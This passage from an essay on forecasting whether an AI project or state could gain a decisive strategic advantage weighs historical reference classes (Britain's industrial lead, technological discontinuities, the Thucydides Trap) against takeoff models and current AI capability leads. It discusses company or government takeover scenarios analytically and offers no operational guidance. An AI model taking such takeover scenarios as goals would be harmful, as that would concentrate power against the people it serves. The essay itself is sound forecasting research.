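Kokotajlo now thought that the more widely progress is distributed, the harder it is for anyone to gain a decisive advantage, which is close to the opposite of his original conclusion. He still believed that faster progress shortens the lead a project needs, and that leads of a few months to a few years are fairly common. He also thought that a company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough for a decisive advantage. The 30% figure was a guess, and he said he was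 confused because his model seemed to conflict with his view that history is full of rapid takeovers.

Kokotajlo had also been picturing a different scenario from his critics. Christiano accepted that a major power might pull ahead and win a war easily, but doubted that a company could. Kokotajlo was imagining a company that used its technology to gain control of the American government through lobbying and activism rather than war.

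### Britain's head start

Britain is the obvious historical test, since it industrialised first. Macmillan's *The Industrial Revolution and the Global Divide* gives these shares of world manufacturing, in per cent:

| | 1750 | 1800 | 1860 | 1880 | 1900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 1.9 | 4.3 | 19.9 | 22.9 | 18.5 |
| United States | 0.1 | 0.8 | 7.2 | 14.7 | 23.6 |
| Germany | 2.9 | 3.5 | 4.9 | 8.5 | 13.2 |
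| China | 32.8 | 33.3 | 19.7 | 12.5 | 6.2 |
| South Asia | 24.5 | 19.7 | 8.6 | 2.8 | 1.7 |

Britain's share of world manufacturing output grew twelvefold between 1750 and 1880 but never reached a quarter. China had a larger share in 1800 than Britain ever did, because so many people lived there.

Output per head is a better measure of how far ahead Britain was. In 1870, only Australia produced more per person, according to the Institute of Economic Affairs (2016). The economic historian Paul Bairoch estimated industrial output per head on a scale where Britain in 1900 is 100. His figures, which Macmillan reprints, give Britain 64 in 1860, Belgium 28 and the United States 21. If output grew steadily between the dates he gives, the United States was the first other country on the list to reach 64, in about 1897, so Britain in 1860 was more than 35 years ahead of the other countries on the list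 by this measure.

Kokotajlo thought 30 years would have been enough to take over the world, but Britain clearly could not have done so. In the 1850s it fought Russia with France as its ally and won only limited concessions. It didn't stop Germany from unifying in 1871 or the United States from overtaking it. By 1913 the United States scored 126 on Bairoch's scale and Britain 115, while Fordham University's figures put Germany ahead of Britain in total industrial production, with 17.7% of the world total to 14%.

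This is evidence against Kokotajlo's claim, but it doesn't refute it. Bairoch's scale measures how widely a country used industrial methods, and Britain's rivals could be decades behind on that measure and still have excellent weapons. France launched the first ocean-going ironclad warship in 1859, a year before Britain launched its own. Kokotajlo meant a lead in everything, including weapons, and the British case shows that a country can have a very long lead in industry without having that kind of lead.

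Britain gained a great deal of power over countries that had not industrialised. It forced China to open ports and give up Hong Kong in 1842, and by the early twentieth century it ruled roughly a quarter of the world's people. But Britain won some of this empire before it had an industrial lead, so the Industrial Revolution cannot explain all of it. The East India Company controlled Bengal by 1765, and even in 1800 Britain produced a smaller share of the world's manufactures than Russia.

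Britain also tried to keep its technology from spreading abroad. It banned skilled mechanics from emigrating until 1825 and exports of textile machinery until 1843, according to Macmillan's *Agents of Industrialization*, but many workers left anyway. *Damming the Flood* (Jeremy 1977) uses Board of Trade records to show that the policy became increasingly hard to enforce, despite the officials' ingenuity. Kokotajlo answers that a whole economy leaks far more than one AI project. That is reasonable, although a project that sells its products to the whole economy gives up some of that protection.

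Industrial technology seems to have spread quickly or slowly depending on which countries one looks at. The United States and Germany caught up with Britain within decades. India's score on Bairoch's scale fell from 7 in 1750 to 2 in 1913, and China's fell from 8 to 3. Coefficient Giving's *The staggering welfare consequences of catch-up growth* reports that British income per head was about five times Mali's in 1800 and is about 25 times as high today. By choosing which of these countries to cite, people can argue either that AI will spread quickly or that it will lead to lasting domination.

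### Looking for sudden jumps

A project might not need a long head start if it made one enormous leap. The research group AI Impacts searched the history of technology for such leaps. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) measures a leap by how many years of progress at the old rate it represents. Suppose a machine's performance had been rising by 2 units a year and stood at 600. Five years later, a new model reached 800. The extra 200 units would normally have taken 100 years, so the new model arrived 95 years early.

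The researchers examined 38 trends and found jumps of at least a century in 15 of them. In 12 trends (32%), the earlier data were regular enough for them to be confident that a jump of that size was real. Ten events caused these clear jumps:

- the Pyramid of Djoser, around 2650 BC
- the *Great Eastern*, a ship about five times as heavy as any before it
- the transatlantic telegraph cables of 1858 and 1866
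- Germany's Paris Gun in the First World War
- the first non-stop transatlantic flight, in 1919
- the George Washington Bridge
- nuclear weapons
- the first intercontinental missile, in 1957
- a new type of superconductor, in 1987

AI Impacts acknowledges that it deliberately looked for such leaps, so its results don't show that a third of technologies make them. According to its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, the team asked for examples on Facebook and Quora, searched Google Images for graphs with abrupt rises, and paid between $50 and $500 for good examples. This produced about 90 suggestions, of which about 50 remained unexamined or unfinished. The team describes its results as at best a loose upper limit on how common such leaps are.

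A forecaster later tried a fairer sample of 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list not compiled with jumps in mind. The forecaster judged that 12 had made a big jump, and guessed that about four (8%) would meet AI Impacts' stricter standard. Such a list still favours technologies that lasted, and both figures are one person's judgement, but they suggest that how AI Impacts chose its cases made a large difference.

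The rate per year is even less certain. Averaging the trends' individual rates gives about 0.1% a year, but pooling the years of all the trends gives about 0.02%, because trends that go back thousands of years then count for much more. At 0.1% a year, a given trend has about a 1% chance of a clear century-long jump in any decade. But someone worried about AI would want to watch many trends at once. If 20 trends mattered and were independent, the chance of at least one such jump in a decade would be about 18%.

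Many of the jumps also gave nobody much power. The *Great Eastern* lost money for years, and the Paris Gun was too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) found more jumps in features such as size than in measures closer to a technology's main purpose. It found no clear jump in American syphilis cases or deaths after penicillin arrived, or in the two AI trends it studied, chess and image recognition.

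A huge jump doesn't guarantee a long lead. By AI Impacts' measure, nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in explosive power per unit of weight, and the Soviet missile of 1957 was about 500 years ahead of the trend in how fast a weapon could cross the Atlantic. In both cases, the other superpower caught up within about four years. The measure compares a technology with what came before it, but decisive strategic advantage also depends on how soon somebody else could do the same.

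### Electricity and other slow cases

Sceptics usually choose slower examples. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades, because organisations take a long time to change how they work. Electricity is one of their main precedents. Factories gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came about 40 years after the first power stations, once owners had redesigned their buildings and production lines around electricity.

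The political scientist Jeffrey Ding thinks the country that adopts a general-purpose technology (one with uses throughout the economy, such as electricity) most widely gains the most from it, even if another country invented it. In ChinaTalk's *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*, he says the gradual spread of iron machinery through the British economy mattered more than the fast-growing cotton industry. The Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony* summarises his argument that Japan led in semiconductors and consumer electronics in the 1980s but did not overtake the United States, because Americans used computers in more kinds of work.

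These cases have their own selection problem. Nobody can be sure that a technology is general-purpose until it has spread through an economy, which usually takes decades, so a list of general-purpose technologies consists mostly of ones that spread widely and slowly. The list leaves out narrower inventions that spread fast, such as X-rays, which doctors were using within months of Wilhelm Röntgen's discovery in November 1895. Leaving these out makes the typical delay look longer. The list also leaves out technologies that people expected to change everything but that never caught on, which makes success look more likely. Old cases may also exaggerate the delay to expect today. Agarwal and Gort found that competitors' entry into new markets sped up greatly over the twentieth century.

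How widely a technology has to spread also depends on the outcome in question. Narayanan and Kapoor's electricity example concerns productivity across an economy, which requires thousands of firms to change. But a government can gain military power from a technology that hardly anyone uses. The United States, for example, dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima three weeks after the first test.

Ding's choice of cases is better than most, because it includes Japan, a technological leader that failed to become the leading power. But he studied only three industrial revolutions. His theory also doesn't imply that leads are short. Britain's lead lasted for decades, partly because other countries were slow to adopt the same methods. If he is right, a country that adopted AI much faster than its rivals could stay ahead for a long time even if they all had similar models.

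### Could one country outgrow the rest?

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, considers a route to a decisive advantage that involves no fighting. At present, large economies grow at roughly the same percentage rate for long periods, so their relative sizes stay much the same. If AI and robots could do all work, however, an economy could turn its output into more workers, which would produce more output. Its growth rate might then rise as it got bigger. In Davidson's simplest version, the growth rate is proportional to output, so that output *Y* at time *t* is:

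*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀/(1 − *kY*₀*t*)

Here *Y*₀ is the starting output and *k* sets the pace. Two countries with different starting outputs follow the same curve, with the larger one further along it. Suppose the leader's economy is 50% larger. At today's growth rate of about 3%, it is 14 years ahead, and that lead stays constant. Once output doubles every two years, a 14-year lead equals seven doublings. Forethought calculates that the leader's economy is then 2⁷, or 128, times as large as the follower's. As in Kokotajlo's example of the two cars, this result depends on neither country learning anything from the other.

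Davidson then drops that assumption. If the other countries trade, they grow as one large economy, so the leader needs more than half of world output to outgrow them. The United States has about a quarter. He thinks AI could raise that share past half, and points out that Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. The ratio of the American economy to the rest of the world's is now about 1 to 3, and multiplying the American side by eight makes it 8 to 3, or about 73% of world output.

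That eightfold rise comes from the most successful case available. France's share of world manufacturing only doubled between 1750 and 1860, and doubling the American side would give the United States 40%. Britain also started from a tiny share, which is much easier to multiply by eight, and even at its peak it made less than a quarter of the world's manufactured goods. Britain's rise shows that a leader's share can grow a lot, but it is weak evidence that one country could exceed half of world manufacturing.

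Davidson's main doubt is whether the leading country could stop others from copying its technology. American AI companies would make the most money by selling their services to factories abroad. German workers, for example, might build new robots in Germany on an American AI's instructions, and Germany would then have the robots and some of the knowledge. To prevent this, the US government would have to block many profitable sales. Davidson thinks this effort is more likely to come from a bloc of allies extending existing controls on chip exports, or from a small group that has seized power in a coup. He thinks a single company could also conceivably outgrow the rest of the world, but only if it could double its factories and machines about once a month, which he considers unlikely.

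In the LessWrong discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, Kokotajlo argued that if AI made research 100 times faster in one country, copying would not keep up, because engineers elsewhere would still take months or years to work out how its products worked. Davidson replied that AI should speed up copying at least as much as invention. Kokotajlo was assuming that only the leader had very advanced AI, while Davidson was assuming that the followers had something nearly as good. Kokotajlo agreed that copying might be almost 100 times faster if both sides had very advanced AI.

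He also repeated his earlier conversion, equating a six-month lead during a hundredfold speed-up with a 50-year lead in military technology. His 2021 correction doesn't rule this out, because he now imagines a project that makes nearly all its progress itself. But the correction does mean that the project must still be six months ahead after the speed-up, and a six-month lead today doesn't guarantee that.

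### How far ahead are the leaders now?

Among models that outsiders can test, leads are currently short. In *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, Artificial Analysis (October 2026) ranked a Google model first on its index of AI capabilities on October 28. By November 17, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second (Artificial Analysis, November 2026, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*), so the Google model had led for less than three weeks. These rankings depend partly on release dates, since a company tends to look strongest just after a release. A writer could make a lead look large by measuring it then, or small by measuring it just before a rival's release.

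The research group METR provides a way to convert time into capability. It measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. METR (November 2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, found that time horizons on its largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. A six-month lead is therefore worth a factor of:

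2^(6/3.6) ≈ 3.2

The best public models reach about 27 hours on METR's newer tasks. At the current pace, a project six months behind would manage tasks of about eight and a half hours. In March 2025 METR put the doubling time at about seven months. At that pace, the leader's tasks would have been only 1.8 times as long as those of a project six months behind. Faster progress has increased the advantage from each month of lead, as Kokotajlo expected, but the change on this measure is about twofold, far short of the 10 to 100 times in his argument.

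A 3.2-fold difference in task length also doesn't imply a 3.2-fold difference in power, and nobody knows how many hours of time horizon would be equivalent to Kokotajlo's 30 years. METR's tasks are mostly software, and a model's score doesn't reflect how many copies its owner can run, or whether the owner has factories, an army or the consent of a government. The difference in power could be larger than 3.2-fold if the longer tasks include the research that produces the next model, or close to nothing if the owner's main obstacle is a shortage of robots.

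In 2019 he imagined the leading companies going quiet and keeping their best work to themselves. Public rankings could miss a lead of this kind, because a company that did this would release weaker models than it could, or none at all, and would appear to be falling behind.

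## How to build a fairer reference class

Most lists of precedents in the AI debate began with a case that somebody already found striking. A fairer list begins with a rule for what belongs on it, written before anyone has counted the results. A researcher could follow these steps:

1. Write down the question, the outcome and the time span.
2. Define a lead using only facts that people could have known before the contest was decided.
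3. List every case that meets the definition, whether or not it is famous.
4. Keep the failures, the leads that nobody used, and the cases in which domination was possible but did not happen.
5. Have people who don't know what the list is meant to prove score the cases.
6. Report the result with several denominators.
7. Publish the list, the sources and the reasons for every exclusion.

For example, the question might be how often a state with a weapon its main rivals lacked gained control of those rivals within 30 years and kept it for another 50. The outcome can take 80 years to observe, so the list should include only leads that began by about 1945. A lead that began in 1990 could not yet have met this standard, so including it would automatically add a failure.

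Selecting cases by the weapons each side had at the start is safer than requiring a lead of, say, 20 years. Nobody knows how long a lead will last until the rivals catch up, and rivals that lost their independence may never have had the chance.

### Setting the boundaries first

Geddes shows how much the choice of cases can matter. Many scholars had concluded that keeping workers weak helped poor countries grow, because Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico had all controlled their unions and grown quickly. Geddes tested this on nearly all the developing countries for which the World Bank had data. She left out a few groups for stated reasons, such as countries that had spent more than a third of the period in civil war. She scored each country from 1, for free unions, to 4, for unions that were banned or under complete government control.

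Among East Asian countries, differences in labour repression accounted for 56% of the variation in growth. In the full sample they accounted for 7%, and countries with more repression grew slightly more slowly. East Asian economies had grown unusually fast, so choosing that region was almost the same as choosing countries for their growth. A list of cases limited to the Americas in the sixteenth century would have a similar fault.

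A study's end date needs the same care. Geddes's example is an essay on Chilean inflation by the economist Albert Hirschman, who thought politicians and competing groups would eventually learn to control it. His figures stopped in 1961, after inflation had fallen from 33% to 10% in two years. Figures up to 1972 showed no sign that anyone had learned to control it. Researchers can fix the end date before looking at the last few results, then check whether moving it by ten years changes the answer.

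### Which non-events count

In most places and years, no one came close to dominating their rivals. *The Possibility Principle* (Mahoney and Goertz, 2004) advises researchers to include a non-event only if the outcome was possible. For example, Canada had no social revolution in 1890, but studying that case would hardly help test a theory of revolutions.

Mahoney and Goertz explain in *A Tale of Two Cultures* that the most informative non-events are those in which all the supposed causes were present but the outcome did not follow. If a theory holds that a large lead and an ambitious ruler together produce domination, a researcher should look hardest for ambitious rulers with large leads who failed to dominate anyone.

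Deciding what was possible takes judgement. *Appendix F*, part of a study of government intervention, objects that any cut-off is subjective when a cause varies by degree. Its author tried two cut-offs, the median and the average of each cause, and found that each excluded a negligible number of cases. The author also argues that irrelevant cases do limited harm, because they only make a real relationship look weaker.

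Cases where success was impossible can help show whether a cause matters, but they can ruin a base rate, as counting every Roman emperor would. If three of 12 cases where success was possible did succeed, the base rate is 25%, and adding 28 impossible cases lowers it to 7.5%. One workable cut-off is to count only cases where the leader could reach its rivals with an armed force. A stricter one is to count only those where it could also have supplied an army of occupation. Researchers should report the base rate under both.

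People can test one kind of claim using successes alone. For example, a single conqueror without a technological lead would refute the claim that no state has ever dominated its rivals without one. Mahoney and Goertz defend studies of this kind against Geddes's criticism. But even if every conqueror had a lead, that would not show that a lead makes conquest likely, since every conqueror also had food, and having food does not make conquest likely.

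### Scoring the cases

Geddes scored the countries herself, knowing which theory she was testing. She published her criteria, so others can check them, but someone with no stake in the answer would judge the borderline cases better.

Keeping historians ignorant of the outcome is hard because anyone who reads about a Spanish landing in Mexico in 1519 will recognise Cortés. A partial solution is to have one person rate the lead, using documents from before the fighting, and another score the outcome without seeing those ratings. A second pair then repeats the work independently.

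The researcher should report how often the pairs agree and how often they would have agreed by chance. If two people each call three-quarters of the cases failures, they will agree 62.5% of the time even if they assign the labels at random, so agreement on 65% of the cases would be barely better than chance.

### More than one denominator

A dispute over Geddes's own work shows why a single count isn't enough. The sociologist Theda Skocpol had argued that foreign threats helped cause the French, Russian and Chinese revolutions. Geddes looked at Latin American countries with the social conditions that Skocpol thought necessary, and found eight cases in which a country lost a war and was invaded or lost territory. Only one of these, Bolivia's defeat in 1935, was followed by a revolution within 20 years. Mexico and Nicaragua had revolutions without a recent defeat. Geddes concluded that this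 cast doubt on Skocpol's argument.

Sekhon, in *Quality Meets Quantity* (2004), noticed that Geddes had not calculated how often revolutions happened without a defeat. He divided the remaining years into 20-year blocks and got a rate of about 1 in 18 or 1 in 34, depending on which countries he included, compared with 1 in 8 after a defeat. Geddes's figures therefore tend to support Skocpol's claim, if Skocpol means that threats make revolution more likely and not that they always cause it.

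They are still weak evidence, because Bolivia is the only revolution in the 1 in 8. If defeat made no difference, at least one revolution would follow eight defeats about 37% of the time if the true rate was 1 in 18, and about 21% of the time if it was 1 in 34.

A list of military leads should likewise include the rate for similar states without a lead, over periods of the same length. It should also give separate rates for all leading states and for those that tried to dominate. Readers can then see what each rate measures, as they can with the roster of Spanish expeditions.

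### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a researcher finds 12 attempts by technologically advanced states to dominate their rivals. Three succeeded and nine failed, so the success rate is 25%. She suspects that some other failures left no record, and judges that at most 12 did. If 12 did, the rate is 3 in 24, or 12.5%. She should report a range of 12.5% to 25%.

If she has two independent sources, she can estimate the number of missing failures instead of guessing it. Suppose two chronicles each mention six failures, and three of these appear in both. The second chronicle recorded half of the failures in the first. If it also recorded half of all failures, there were 12 in total, so three are missing from both. Biologists estimate fish populations the same way, by marking some fish and seeing how many turn up in a second catch. With three successes and 12 failures, the success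 rate is 3 in 15, or 20%.

The estimate of three is probably too low. Both chronicles are likely to record dramatic failures and omit obscure ones, which makes the sources look more complete than they are. The researcher should therefore keep the wider range.

She has also found two states that had a lead and never used it. Her result depends on what she does with them.

| Treatment of the two unused leads | No failures missing | 12 failures missing |
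|---|---|---|
| Left out | 3 of 12 (25%) | 3 of 24 (12.5%) |
| Counted as not dominating | 3 of 14 (21%) | 3 of 26 (12%) |
| Counted as having the power to dominate | 5 of 14 (36%) | 5 of 26 (19%) |

Unlike the other rows, the bottom row estimates how often a state *could* have dominated its rivals. Treating two cases differently raises the estimate from 21% to 36% with no failures missing. The researcher should publish the whole table, because a reader who saw only one cell could easily mistake it for the answer to their own question.

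Even with perfect records, chance makes three successes in 12 attempts compatible with a wide range of true success rates. A true rate of 10% would produce at least three successes about 11% of the time, and a true rate of 50% would produce three or fewer about 7% of the time.

The range of 12.5% to 25% also assumes that all the missing cases were failures, which is less safe for periods before writing.

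### The Thucydides Trap

The political scientist Graham Allison published a list of this general kind in *Destined for War* (2017). He identified 16 cases since the late fifteenth century in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, and 12 of them ended in war. He called the danger of war in such cases the Thucydides Trap, after the Greek historian who blamed the Peloponnesian War on the growth of Athenian power and the fear it caused in Sparta. Allison mainly wanted to know whether the United States and China would fight.

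Critics challenged how Allison had chosen and divided the cases. Joseph Nye, also a political scientist at Harvard, objected that it was unclear what counted as a case. Britain, then the leading power, let Prussia create the German Empire in 1871 but fought Germany in 1914. Allison's list includes the later rivalry but not the earlier peaceful one. Adding it would change the result to 12 wars in 17 cases, or 71%. In a 2020 book, Steve Chan also criticised the selection of cases and the definitions of "rising" and "ruling" powers.

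Allison replied that he had tried to include every case since 1500 in which a rising power challenged a major ruling power, and that the usual worry about an unrepresentative sample therefore did not apply. He put the list online and invited readers to suggest cases he had missed. He also stressed that he did not think war was inevitable.

This is a good answer to the charge that he simply picked wars, and he was right to publish the list. But the list is complete only if he could recognise every case. Historians are more likely to describe a country's rise as a challenge if it led to a war. If the ruling power gave way early, there may have been no crisis for them to write about. Nine missing peaceful cases would be enough to bring the share of wars below half.

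Other corrections would raise the figure. One of the four peaceful cases is Germany's rise in Europe since 1990, alongside Britain and France. The three are allies, and Britain and France have nuclear weapons. If war between them was never a realistic possibility, Mahoney and Goertz's rule would exclude the case, leaving 12 wars in 15 cases, or 80%.

The larger problem is the lack of a comparison group. European great powers spent much of the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries fighting each other. Allison's case of the Habsburgs and the Ottomans covers most of those two centuries, so it was very likely to include a war whether or not either side was rising. To show that a rising power makes war more likely, he would need to know how often great powers fought over similar periods when none was overtaking another.

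His list also can't supply a base rate for decisive strategic advantage, because it records whether a war happened, not whether the winner gained lasting control. Anyone reusing the cases for that purpose would have to score all 16 again.

### Why no class is uniquely right

Of Allison's 16 cases, 12 of the 14 before 1945 ended in war, and neither of the two later ones did. Someone who thinks nuclear weapons changed everything will use only the later cases and get a war rate of 0%, while someone who thinks human nature matters more will use all 16 and get 75%.

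The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that this difficulty affects every useful account of probability, not only those that define it as a frequency. Any event, like the bomber pilot's flight, belongs to several classes, and its probability can differ between them. He concluded that probabilities are always relative to some condition. We can ask how likely war is *given* that a rising power faces a ruling one, or *given* that both have nuclear weapons, but war has no probability independent of such conditions.

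*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) illustrates the reference class problem with a rodeo. A thousand people attended, but only ten paid. Nine of the ten Boy Scouts there paid, and so did two of the three Canadians. Alfred was the only Canadian Boy Scout. The chance that he didn't pay is 99% if we treat him as a spectator, 10% as a Scout and 33% as a Canadian.

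In fact, we can deduce from these numbers that Alfred paid. Nine Scouts and two Canadians paid, but only ten people paid in total, so one of them was both a Scout and a Canadian. Specific evidence can sometimes settle a question that base rates leave open. Historical cases rarely allow such a deduction, so a researcher with two defensible reference classes usually has to report both.

### The record of reference class forecasting

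For more than 20 years, planners of large construction projects have used past cases to make forecasts. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed in 1979 that people should take an "outside view", starting with how similar ventures turned out instead of the details of their own plan. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects, developed this idea into a method called reference class forecasting. A planner collects similar finished projects, looks at how far each went over budget and adjusts her estimate accordingly. If half of comparable railways cost at least 40% more than planned, she adds 40% to have an even chance of staying within budget.

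Britain made the method compulsory for large government projects in 2003. *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* (Park, 2021) found that 39 large British transport projects approved after then went over budget by an average of 5%. An earlier government study of 50 large public projects had found an average overrun of 38%. Of the 39 projects, 62% stayed within budget, against a target of 50%. Among 68 American projects that did not use the method, 53% stayed within budget, against a target of 70%.

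These results are encouraging, with some reservations. The earlier study covered many kinds of public projects, so it isn't a perfect match for the later transport projects. Park counted only completed projects, which leaves out some of the worst ones that were cancelled. The method also works by raising budgets, so a smaller overrun doesn't mean a project cost less.

Individual forecasts were still often far off. The British projects ranged from 58% under budget to 176% over. A transport ministry with dozens of projects can tolerate these errors because they mostly cancel out, but someone estimating whether AI will lead to world domination has only one case.

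Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, in *Reference class forecasting*, reviewed 61 papers and found generally positive results, with important exceptions. In a study of 52 projects, using a reference class more similar to the new project made forecasts more accurate, but also less reliable because fewer projects qualified. A study of 57 hydropower projects found that the method would have prevented some bad dams but also some good ones, with no overall economic gain.

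Flyvbjerg doubted that the method would help much when forecasters had political reasons to mislead. Kahneman told Park that it could still help if an independent body checked the figures. That is another reason for outsiders to score the cases in a list about AI, since many people who write about an AI race would gain or lose from the policies they recommend.

### If AI is unlike everything before it

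Flyvbjerg thinks the outside view helps most with projects that an organisation has never tried before. An obvious objection is that no past case resembles advanced AI closely enough to be useful. Planners have made similar objections to Flyvbjerg, who calls the habit of insisting that "our project is different" uniqueness bias.

But a city building its first tram can learn from other cities' trams, whereas nobody has built a superintelligence. Cantarelli and colleagues describe one study in which the method beat its competitors only when the past projects were sufficiently similar to the new one. So the objection is serious, and it is a reason to state the differences, estimate their effects, and give the base rate less weight if the differences are very large.

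One way to do this is with odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A probability of 25% is odds of 1 to 3. Multiplying odds by a factor never produces a probability above 100%, whereas tripling a probability of 40% would give 120%.

The invented list has three successes in 12 attempts, or odds of 1 to 3. If rivals could easily copy the leader's methods in seven of those attempts, and one of the seven succeeded, the odds for that group would be 1 to 6, half the odds for the whole list. Someone who thinks AI will be easy to copy could therefore halve the odds, lowering the estimate from 25% to 14%. But this adjustment depends on how a single case is classified. If one of the other two successes turned out to have involved easily copied methods, the success rate would be 25% in both groups (2 of 8 and 1 of 4), and the adjustment would disappear.

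Speed and secrecy are harder to estimate from history. Suppose a believer in AI takeover thinks that the speed of AI progress triples the odds, and that a project's ability to hide its progress multiplies them by 1.5:

1/3 × 1/2 × 3 × 1.5 = 0.75

That is a probability of about 43%. A sceptic thinks that rivals' copying will speed up as much as the leader's research, and that secrets will leak, so she leaves both factors at 1 and stays at 14%. Accepting the believer's view of secrecy would raise her estimate only to 20%, while accepting his view of speed would raise it to 33%, so they should mostly argue about speed.

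The danger is that people will choose the factors that give the answer they already wanted. Some precautions would help:

- One person should choose the differences and their factors before seeing the base rate, while somebody else compiles the list.
- People on both sides should propose differences, so that the list includes some that raise the estimate and some that lower it.
- Each factor should also apply to past cases. If speed triples the odds, leads in fast-moving technologies should have led to domination more often than leads in slow-moving ones.
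- Nobody should count the same difference twice. Copying and secrecy overlap, because a rival can't copy something it doesn't know about.

A long list of small adjustments deserves particular suspicion. Ten factors of 1.5 each multiply the odds by 58, which would turn a 25% chance into 95%.

### Relying on a model instead

Some people would rather set the historical record aside and model how AI could produce a decisive advantage. The model might include, for example, how quickly AI can improve its own research, how much rivals can copy and how soon a lead in software becomes a lead in weapons. This approach can account for the features that make AI unusual. Laplace's rule can give an estimate even when there are no past successes, but it can't account for how the new technology works.

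Nuclear weapons show how well prediction from an understanding of the physics can work. Before July 1945, nobody had caused a nuclear explosion, and experience with earlier explosives would have suggested that no single bomb could destroy a city. The physicists of the Manhattan Project expected otherwise because they understood chain reactions and had measured many of the quantities involved. Even so, when they bet on the power of the first test, which turned out to be equivalent to about 20,000 tons of TNT, Robert Oppenheimer guessed 300 tons and Edward Teller 45,000.

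Models of AI takeoff depend on poorly measured quantities. They can also contain mistakes that go unnoticed for months, as Kokotajlo's argument about soft takeoff did. Roth and Tolbert point out that a theory of how something works still has to be tested against data, and that several theories may fit the data equally well.

Roth and Tolbert are more optimistic about predictions that people make many times. If two models disagree about thousands of hospital patients, researchers can check what happened to them and correct at least one model. Nobody will observe thousands of AI takeovers, but models of takeoff also make predictions about more frequent events, such as how many months a rival needs to match a new AI system. A model that keeps getting these wrong deserves less trust when it predicts a takeover.

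Single historical cases can also test a model's individual steps. Mahoney and Goertz compare this to detective work, in which one piece of evidence can overturn a theory that otherwise fits. Suppose a model attributes a leading state's past success to secrecy. A document showing that its main rival already had the design would count heavily against that explanation, even if secretive states usually did well.

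Forecasters can combine base rates and models. Cantarelli and colleagues describe a study by Robert Bordley that took its starting estimate from a reference class and then updated it with a model. The combined forecast had a smaller error than either method alone, though Bordley tested it on simulated decisions, not real projects.

A simpler approach is to take a weighted average. Suppose the historical cases suggest a 10% chance of domination and a model suggests 60%. Someone who gives the model 30% of the weight gets 0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 10%, or 25%. Someone who gives it 70% of the weight gets 45%. They could agree about every past case and every step of the model and still be 20 points apart. The best guide to the model's weight is probably its record on smaller predictions.
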